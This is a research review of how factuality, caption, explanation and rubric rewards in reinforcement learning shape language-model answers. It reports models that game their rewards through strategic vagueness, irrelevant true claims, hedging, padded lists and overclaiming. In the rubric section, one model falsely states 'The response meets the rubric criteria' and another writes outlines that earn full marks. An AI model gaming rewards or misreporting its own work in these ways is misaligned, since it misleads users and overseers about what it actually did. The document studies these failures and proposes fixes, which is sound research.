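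With this term, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than F/(T + 1). Using the averages in the table, that threshold is about 50% for the starting model and about 73% for the model trained on precision alone. As a model becomes more accurate, a new claim must be more likely to be supported to raise the reward, and general facts are usually more likely to be supported than specific ones. The reward therefore discourages very short answers but still favours general statements. The ablation has no run with plain precision, so this explanation is untested.

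The answers did lose detail at an earlier stage. Before reinforcement learning, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest plain precision. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, while precision rose to 55.9%. A short answer with a few safe claims has a good chance of being selected this way, though the new format, in which the model reasons at length before answering, may also have contributed. The loss of detail did not seem to hurt the answers in GPT-4o's judgments, where the win rate was 51.0%.

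Another method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter, so to keep the model from learning to write shorter answers, the two had to be within about 10% of each other in length. The trained model gave 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the starting model, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

Some of the vagueness that training introduced was an improvement. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model gave a founder and an exact founding date, both wrong. It also made up a number of emergency visits and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model named no founder and described the emergency department only as among the busiest in the city. It probably could not have given the correct number of visits, so this vagueness was honest rather than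 strategic. But its answer also repeated the address and the founding year, and included the statement that the hospital was equipped for emergencies.

### True facts about something else

The precision term gives no credit to an answer that only admits ignorance of the subject. Such an answer makes no claims, so it scores 0/(0 + 1) = 0, while an answer that gives correct facts about a related subject can score close to 1.

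Amatya and colleagues saw the result when they retrained a model with Meta's reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer had a precision term of 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and the precision term was 0.67. This run left out the relevance term, but at Meta's setting that term could have added at most 0.1 to the reward of a better answer.

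True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies. The figure was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers, so the retraining did not make such claims unusually common. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This run did not reproduce Meta's gains, but it doesn't rule them out, because it used only about a tenth of Meta's training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

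Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that such rewards cause the drift. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they report training a different model, Qwen3-8B, with a VeriScore reward. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general answer quality, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. They noticed that the model added correct but irrelevant information and replaced informative details with high-level statements that were trivially true.

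Errors by the checker also push models toward general claims. VeriScore treats a true claim the same as a false one if it finds no evidence for it. Two researchers on Amatya's team judged 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore is presumably most likely to reject a true claim when the claim concerns a little-known detail.

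### How much detail survives other training

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to prevent both habits by giving no partial credit. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a similar term, which adds to the reward only if reference material supports every claim.

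Adding filler can't raise such a reward by diluting an error, but longer answers are riskier. If each claim is 95% likely to be correct, and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. An answer with almost no claims is safest. To keep answers informative, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a separate penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. When they set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty solved the problem.

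With a suitable penalty, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to leave out what it was unsure of. Counting claims does not show whether the remaining ones were as specific as before, since "in the 1860s" and "in 1867" each count as one claim.

Three other methods had very different effects on detail:

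- *Claims that the model believes.* *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained models on their own answers after removing claims that a probe of their internal activations classed as false.
- *FactAlign.* This method favours answers that score well on precision and quantity combined, with a target of 100 supported claims.
- *FAITH.* This method trains a model on short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues retrained it and then asked for biographies, whose average length fell from 274 words to 3.

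The table compares these methods with the two stages of Meta's training and with the all-or-nothing reward. The tests differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Training | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, imitation of the most precise answers | 45.0% | 55.9% | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Meta, main model | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 |
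| All-or-nothing reward, biographies | 23.8% | 54.2% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Claims that the model believes, biographies by Mistral | 29.6% | 76.6% | About 19 | About 8 |
| FactAlign, published model | 67.5% | 73.0% | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| FAITH, biographies | 35.1% | 37.4% | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The number of supported claims rose in the two cases where the reward increased with that number. It fell in the three cases where the model imitated texts that were short or chosen for accuracy. The all-or-nothing reward also gave no credit for detail, but the penalty for changing the model seems to have prevented a loss of detail.

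The loss in the Mistral row is partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers cut all the training texts to the same number of claims to make a fair comparison between several ways of choosing claims. Brevity alone produced about half of the total improvement in precision, which rose from 29.6% to 53.4% in the control condition, where the researchers kept claims at random.

In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable steps. Answers from three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, while a combined score for precision and quantity rose. When the researchers switched some labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, so the labels control how much the model includes. But the quantity part of the score stops rising at its target, so an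 answer already above the target could lose some correct claims without a penalty.

Training can also discourage omission. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by rewarding coverage of a checklist of facts as well as truthfulness. Another approach is to let the user decide how much detail to give up. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) varied the share of training claims that the model already knew, and found that a higher share led to fewer errors but less information. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to aim for a requested level of accuracy, using examples that omit only as many of the least certain details as that level requires. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the model's answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested. Its answers were also more informative than theirs at any given level of accuracy.

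## Hedged image captions and padded answer lists

Scores that count true claims do not measure how firmly a writer makes them. A model describing a picture can avoid a mistake about an awning's colour by omitting the colour or by writing "red or orange". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write long image captions, is unusual in counting hedge phrases as well as false claims and missing facts.

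They first trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images as input, to imitate captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each. Gemini also acted as the judge, and its verdicts set the rewards.

### Comparing two captions claim by claim

The judge receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption by Gemini. It lists the differences between the captions, then checks each one against the image. Suppose the reference mentions "four chairs under a red awning" and the model writes "chairs under a red or orange awning". The judge should list two differences, the number of chairs and the colour of the awning. If the picture clearly shows four chairs and a red awning, the model has omitted the number and hedged on the colour.

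Under the judge's instructions, "A or B", "possibly A" and "might be A" are errors if the image clearly supports one answer, but acceptable if the image is unclear.

The reference caption may be wrong, so accuracy is judged against the image. The reference shows which details a caption could have included. In a separate test, Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per caption with a human-written caption for comparison, but only 0.44 with the image alone. A reference caption thus sets the level of detail expected, much as the words "what date" do in a short question.

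The judge also rates the severity of each error. Errors of style have a weight of 1, missing details 1.25 and false claims 1.6. Let D be the number of differences, E the total weight of the model's errors and F the total weight of the reference's errors. The developers tested two rewards:

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E − F)/(1.6D)

actor-only reward = 1 − E/(1.6D)

The "actor" is the model in training. Suppose its caption and the reference caption differ on five points. The model's caption has one false claim and one missing detail, and the reference has one false claim. The relative reward is then 0.42 and the actor-only reward is 0.64. If the reference had three false claims instead, the relative reward would rise to 0.62 and the actor-only reward would stay at 0.64.

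The relative reward gives the model more reason to add details. If the model correctly mentions something the reference leaves out, the judge can count the omission against the reference, which raises the model's reward.

A very short or noncommittal caption could look perfect because the judge might find no errors or differences in it. Both versions therefore give a fixed, neutral reward when the judge finds no differences, so even a caption that matches the reference on every point gets only the neutral reward.

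The severity weights affect when the model should guess. Suppose the reference includes a shop's name, and the model is unsure of it. The penalty is 1.25 for leaving the name out and 1.6 for getting it wrong. If the number of differences stays the same, guessing has the lower expected penalty when the guess is more than 22% likely to be right, since 1 − 1.25/1.6 is about 0.22. The next table compares this threshold with the results for three sets of weights under the relative reward.

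| Weights for style, omission and falsehood | Guessing pays above | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Hedging is the worst choice if the judge notices it. The instructions suggest classing a hedged colour as a false claim about colour, which would normally incur the full 1.6 penalty. So hedging about something clearly visible helps only if the judge doesn't penalise it.

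### Shorter captions under a single score

The developers also trained the model with a simpler reward, an overall score from 0 to 10 that the judge gave each caption. They told the judge to consider how much of the important content the caption covered, to penalize false claims more than omissions, to penalize strategic hedging, and not to reward length by itself.

The captions soon earned high rewards but became much shorter. They made fewer false claims but left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. A public test of caption detail shows this loss (higher scores are better).

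| Reward | Counting objects | Average of nine skills |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| Overall score, with reference | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| Overall score, without reference | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| Relative | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| Actor-only | 45.6 | 69.3 |

Counting suffered most under the overall score, as one would expect if the model had begun to write "several chairs" instead of "four chairs", though the developers did not test whether it had.

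Telling a judge to value coverage was evidently not enough, likely in part because a missing fact is harder to notice than a false one. When the developers compared Gemini's counts with GPT-5.2's, the rank correlation was 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts.

Captions can shrink even when the reward measures coverage separately. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a smaller model for accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and good writing, and the average caption became 38% shorter. Setting a maximum length made no difference, but the captions grew to 55% above their original length when the writing reward required a caption between half and twice as long as the reference.

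In another test, Ye and colleagues removed their rule that a claim counts as correct only if it concerns something a person could point to in the image. The model then filled much of its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks with claims that nobody could refute, such as that the photograph "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility". It scored 63.5 on a test of whether captions can answer questions about an image, compared with 75.0 with the rule and 70.0 before training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also denies credit for reasonable inferences about things that nobody can point to.

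Other rewards make captions longer. CapRL rewards a caption when a second model can correctly answer questions about the image from the caption alone. In the same comparison, its captions were about three times as long as the original model's and lost more often to other models' captions in head-to-head judgments.

### A penalty on hedge words

The developers of *ClaimDiff-RL* did not rely on the judge alone to catch hedges. They also searched each caption for a fixed list of phrases:

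- *Words of doubt*, such as "possibly", "probably", "perhaps", "seems", "appears" and "might be".
- *Approximations*, such as "about", "around", "roughly" and "some kind of".
- *Alternatives*, such as "red or orange", when they concern objects, colours or numbers.
- *Admissions of uncertainty*, such as "hard to tell" and "not entirely sure".

A caption may contain one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

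For example, if a 180-word caption has seven hedges, two are allowed and the other five are penalized. Its reward is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so a reward of 0.70 falls to 0.42. A caption of the same image with more errors but no hedges might get 0.55, so the penalty moves it above the hedged caption.

At a reward of 0.70, the first hedge over the limit lowers the reward by about 0.067. Under the relative reward, a false claim lowers it by 1/(2D), where D is the number of points on which the captions differ. If they differ on eight or more points, the extra hedge reduces the reward more than the error it might have prevented. With fewer differences, a hedge that gets past the judge can still give a higher reward than the error would.

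The developers tested the penalty by training with the relative reward alone and with the penalty added. The first three rows below come from 160 test images. The last row comes from 3,000 other images and gives the average number of errors in the model's caption minus the number in Gemini's.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge phrases as a share of words | 1.75% | 0.89% |
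| False claims per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors beyond those in Gemini's caption | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty roughly halved the rate of hedge phrases, which works out to about 2.2 hedges in a 250-word caption instead of 4.4. A caption of that length can contain two hedges without being penalized, so the model seems to have cut its hedges to about that limit.

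The other changes are small, at about 13 fewer false claims and 6 more missing facts across the 160 images. The counts come from Gemini's labels, and human experts who checked about 300 of these found 87% correct. Still, the result is some evidence that the model did not simply turn doubtful guesses into confident ones, since that should have produced more false claims. The model may have been right about much of what it had hedged, or it may have dropped or reworded the doubtful parts.

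The comparison shows only that a model trained with the penalty hedges less than one trained without it, at least in the phrases on the list. It does not show that reinforcement learning created the hedging, because *ClaimDiff-RL* gives no hedge rate for the model before this stage of training, or for the Gemini captions it had learned to imitate. A rate of 1.75% could be higher than the starting rate, the same or lower.

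The developers used the same list to penalize hedging and to measure the penalty's effect, so a model could appear to hedge less by changing its vocabulary. The published list omits "likely", "suggests" and "resembles". A model could also write "a shop" instead of "possibly a bakery", replacing a hedge with a vague claim that only the judge can catch. The developers acknowledge that models may learn to hedge in ways the list misses. The list may also match phrases that aren't hedges, such as "a scarf around her neck" or "a logo appears in the corner", and so overcount hedging.

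The penalty also does not depend on the image. It counts phrases from a list, so it applies even to a hedge the judge can excuse, such as one about an unreadable sign. "About 40 people" may be the best description of a crowd too dense to count, but "about" is on the list.

GRPO makes this a problem for honest captions in particular. If all eight captions of a foggy street have the same number of hedges, the penalty hardly changes which ones training favours. But if one caption says "a bakery" where the others say "possibly a bakery", that caption avoids the penalty, and the image may contain nothing to contradict it. Penalizing only the hedges that the judge finds unjustified would prevent this, but would again depend on the judge noticing them.

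### Padded lists of reasons

A writer who doesn't know which of several facts explains a decision can also hedge by listing them all, without expressing any doubt.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, studied this with a model that explains the decisions of a security policy. The policy allows or blocks requests from an AI agent based on ten facts, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. A correct explanation names a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and removing any fact from the set would break that guarantee. In one case, the policy blocked an email because the tool could send data out, the destination was a public website and the message contained login credentials. The user also had two earlier violations, but these made no difference.

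The model has no direct access to the policy. It can submit altered requests to check the effect on the decision, or check whether a set of facts is enough to force the decision.

If a set of facts is enough, so is any larger set that contains it, and all ten facts together are always enough. A longer list is therefore a weaker claim, just as "in 2021" is weaker than an exact date.

The first reward gave 0.25 for a list that was enough to force the decision, up to 0.25 for recall (the share of the decisive facts that the list included) and up to 0.15 for precision (the share of listed facts that were relevant). It added 0.20 for an exact answer and 0.15 for answering properly. The later reward raised the bonus for an exact answer to 0.50, reduced most of the other terms and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus fact. The table gives the totals for a model that submits no altered requests, since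 these carry a small penalty.

| List | First reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the decisive facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two decisive facts and one irrelevant one | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two of three decisive facts | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Suppose the model is sure of two facts and unsure about a third. Under the first reward, adding the third fact raises the expected reward if the fact is more than 32% likely to matter. Under the later reward, the threshold is 49%. The model could often find out whether the third fact mattered by asking if the first two were enough, which took only one turn.

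With the first reward, padding appeared within 25 training steps. On the 24 requests used to track progress, the average surplus grew from 0.5 to 2.0 facts and the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33%, while the reward rose slightly. The verifier made no mistakes, so the problem was how the reward combined its measurements.

The later reward removed the advantage of padding but did not reliably teach the model to find the right list. Exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the tracking requests. On 64 other requests, they rose only from 53% to 56%, an increase that could be due to chance, while the average surplus fell from 1.17 to 0.75 facts. A second run, from a separately trained starting model, ended with 6% exact answers and a surplus of 3.5 facts. Its reward also fell, so this model had lost the ability to do the task rather than learned to exploit the reward.

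*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a companion paper by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), gives clearer evidence that a reward can create padding. In this study, the model could read the policy and wrote a short explanation, and a program extracted the facts cited in the explanation. The researchers counted these facts from the start of training and compared several rewards. The true score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.731 before training.

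| Reward | Run | Facts cited, early to late in training | Words, early to late in training | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 | 0.838 |
| True score | 2 | 4.0 to 3.8 | 67 to 50 | 0.905 |
| Whether the facts are enough | 1 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 | 0.667 |
| Whether the facts are enough | 2 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 68 to 58 | 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 | 0.692 |

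The lists grew only under the rewards that ignored irrelevant facts. One late explanation received a perfect reward even though only three of the eight facts it cited mattered. The padded explanations used fewer words than earlier ones, so a limit on length would not have caught the problem.

The harm recurred in ten more runs with different software, and in some cases a different model, but it was smaller. Training on whether the facts were enough lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10 relative to training on the true score itself, while the drop in the original runs was about 0.22. The drop was statistically clear in seven of the ten new runs.

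Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards. Precision can encourage omission in biographies, but here it discourages padding.

Even a score that includes precision can hide padding. When the researchers tested their models on five real policies, the model that padded its lists had the highest combined score, 0.779, although the differences in this score could be due to chance. It cited nearly every fact, and its high recall (0.965) made up for its low precision (0.702).

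## Checklist rewards that produce overclaiming

Rewards based on a rubric (a checklist of criteria for one particular question) can push models towards overclaiming, which means asserting more than they can support, whereas rewards for precision pushed them towards fewer or more general claims. A model giving medical advice can always add another sentence, while a list of reasons can grow only until it includes all ten facts.

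Developers use rubrics for questions whose answers they can't check with a program or a reference answer. A language model judges which of a rubric's criteria an answer meets and adds up their weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the makers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and other production models train with criteria of this kind.

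Suppose someone asks what to do about a sprained ankle, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer says to rest and cool the ankle (3 points).
- It describes the signs of a fracture (3 points).
- It says when to see a doctor (3 points).
- It contains no false statements (1 point).

An accurate answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor scores 7 out of 10. If the model adds a paragraph that says when to see one but also makes a false statement about painkillers, the score rises to 9. A second false statement wouldn't lower the score, because the answer has already lost the point for accuracy.

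Let q be the probability that an extra claim meets a new criterion worth w points. Let e be the probability that it introduces the answer's first error, which costs v points. Adding the claim raises the expected score if

qw > ev

If an answer already contains an error, e is zero, so any claim with some chance of meeting a criterion is worth adding. A model that is not penalized for wrong answers to short questions has the same reason to guess.

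### Fuller answers with more mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GRPO and a public collection of rubrics. They sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 questions by what the judge has to check. The table also shows how often the model met each kind of criterion before and after medical training with the better of two judges.

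| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
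| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five kinds of criteria, which an answer can meet by containing something, carry 90.2% of the weight, and the last two carry 8.6%. With about 26 criteria per question, the average criterion is worth about 3.9% of the total, slightly more than all the correctness criteria together. Meeting one more average criterion would therefore make up for failing every correctness criterion. The untrained model already failed most of the correctness criteria, so it often had few of those points to lose.

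The three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7. The right-hand columns give their ratings on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
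|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Factual correctness ratings fell as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of false claims, not their share, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims was no higher. The model seems to have made more claims of about the same reliability rather than bolder ones, though a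 patient would still read more false statements.

The model also learned to add caution where the rubric rewarded it. Safety disclaimers rose more than anything else on the list, although the judges did not find the answers any safer.

Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller declines on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings did not see them. A more likely reason is that answers to the HealthBench questions grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

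*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar side effect in another setting. After training with a rubric reward, the model had about 2% more failures on criteria that require it to avoid making things up.

A weaker judge wrongly credits more criteria. When GPT-4o-mini set the reward for medical answers, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, the judge had checked only the broad topic for about a fifth of the wrongly credited criteria. Such a judge might accept "blood volume changes in pregnancy" when the rubric requires an answer to state that plasma increases more than red cells. A rubric reward can therefore encourage vague claims as well as surplus ones.

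### Changing how the points add up

The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues shows that these changes occurred together, but not that the rubric's structure caused them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing causation because it keeps the criteria fixed and changes how they combine.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, and its appropriateness, which is its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria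 that applied.

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions to see which edits would raise the reward. The figures below are changes in the reward, in points out of 100. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

| Edit | Criteria scored separately | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
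| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

With separate scoring, a model could delete the key advice, name one more item and come out ahead.

ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In one rubric, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, mentioning whiplash originally earned 7 of 233 points regardless of the rest of the answer. Under ProRubric, it counts only if the rest of the explanation of possible causes is also satisfactory. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds credit if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

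The next table gives averages over three training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria scored separately | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| The same, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
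| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. ProRubric recovered 38%, but its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's and much less appropriate. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material is still rewarded.

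Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score was simpler, worked equally well on these questions, and didn't require rewriting the rubrics. Adding a criterion to ProRubric that the answer must stay within the question raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, but that criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure.

The best medical results came from training a model to imitate answers that had each scored highest of six on their rubric. That model reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. So selecting answers by rubric score did not cause the damage here. Imitation hurt performance elsewhere, including a 12-point loss by a larger model on a difficult science test.

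### Claiming to have met the rubric

A model can also make false claims about its own answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize the score. They then trained the smaller model on science questions with a rubric reward.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The response did not contain the derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. Shan and Shao describe a similar trick, in which a model claims to have ensured safety but has not done the necessary reasoning.

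After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore claims of compliance and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could have rejected these claims the first time, since they were about the text it was grading.

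In another run, the larger model was instructed to write a complete answer, not to maximize the score, and the trained model began to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to discuss the performance implications and provide an example, and again received full marks. By step 896, a search had flagged 42.6% of answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Such an outline hardly asserts anything, so a fact-checker would find little to refute. A rubric reward can therefore produce either overclaiming or evasion when the judge gives credit for content that an answer only promises.

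Wang and colleagues largely avoided both problems by changing the first stage. Their model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After the same rubric training, the search for claims of compliance flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading hardly changed its score. They did not use the stricter judge to set rewards during training, so its effect there is unknown.

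### How much the prices explain

The simplest explanation for the drift is that checklist rewards give credit for extra claims and barely penalize false ones. Experimental evidence from medicine supports the part about extra claims. The credit they received, measured before training, predicted the later damage, and changing how the criteria were combined reduced it.

Other subjects fit this pattern less well. In science, naming an item did not raise the score, but adding relevant material that nobody had requested raised it by 10.8 points, and appropriateness fell by 11.2. In creative and practical writing, such additions raised the score by 18.9 points, but appropriateness also rose, by 16.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain this exception. The new weights in the medical experiment did not help either, although they tripled the value of critical criteria and stopped rewarding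 formatting and duplicates. They still rewarded most other additions, which may be why they failed.

The second half of the explanation has weaker support. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a rubric that deducted 10 points for claiming that saffron tea treats mild depression as well as other antidepressants do, and awarded 7 for discussing trial evidence while preserving uncertainty. The original model made the false claim, and the trained one hedged appropriately. This result matches what the explanation predicts, but it is a single example.

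*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubrics that penalize unsupported reasoning. Cases in which a model reached the right answer without a valid argument fell from 175 to 50 even though its answers grew longer, so longer answers need not mean more overclaiming. But none of these experiments varied only the penalty for a false claim. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific errors.

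Differences in reward also cannot explain why the two models in *OPD Before RL* behaved so differently, because both were trained with the same rubric reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model learned to claim compliance from the answers it imitated, and that the reward then made such claims common.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) improved results without changing the criteria's average relative weights. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a given prompt. They suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, no longer earns reward every time.

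A model with 8 billion parameters trained with half the criteria removed scored 57.4 on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4 in the ordinary run, according to a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. Removing the criteria reduced the decline in the science score, but it still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run.

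## Paying more for a finer correct answer

If "in 1867" and "in the 1860s" earn the same credit when correct, a model gains nothing by giving the exact year. A designer could encourage precision by giving more credit for finer answers when they are correct. People already seem to judge answers this way. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the rankings fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

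In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), participants learned that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, then compared two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Ninety percent preferred "140 to 150", although it is false and "50 to 300" is true. A verifier that looked only for false statements would choose "50 to 300". The midpoints of the two ranges are about equally far from 159, so participants evidently accepted a small error in exchange for a much narrower range.

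They would probably not accept every miss. Yaniv and Foster divide an estimate's error by the width of its range. "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" are both nearly 30 countries too low, but the ratio is about 1.5 for the wide range and 14 for the narrow one. By this measure, a more precise speaker has to come closer to the truth.

People who make estimates also tend to favor precision. When 43 participants were asked for ranges they were 95% sure of, only 43% of the ranges contained the answer. The median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that one reason is that listeners can tell at once whether an answer is informative but often learn much later whether it was accurate. A model rewarded for immediate human approval might therefore become too exact rather than too vague.

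*Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting* describes people balancing the same two aims when they decide how precisely to report a memory. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people knew little, any answer they could be confident of would be too vague to be useful, so they often gave a more precise one than their confidence supported. Being allowed to answer "don't know" helped them avoid this conflict.

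### Questions with several correct answers

To reward detail, a grader needs a ranking of correct answers by how fine they are. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers listed from fine to coarse. For example, the answers to where Fiona Lewis was born are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". A language model wrote the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata. Every answer in a hand-checked sample was correct, but a few were uninformative, such as "a music label" when the question was which label represents a singer.

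An answer that matches level i of the list scores exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how fast the score falls. If λ is 0.5, the first three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing never lowers the score.

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to get answers at the right level of detail from an existing model. It samples several answers and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For example, ChatGPT gave the birth date of a professor named Mark Bils as 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. These answers combine into "1958", which is correct.

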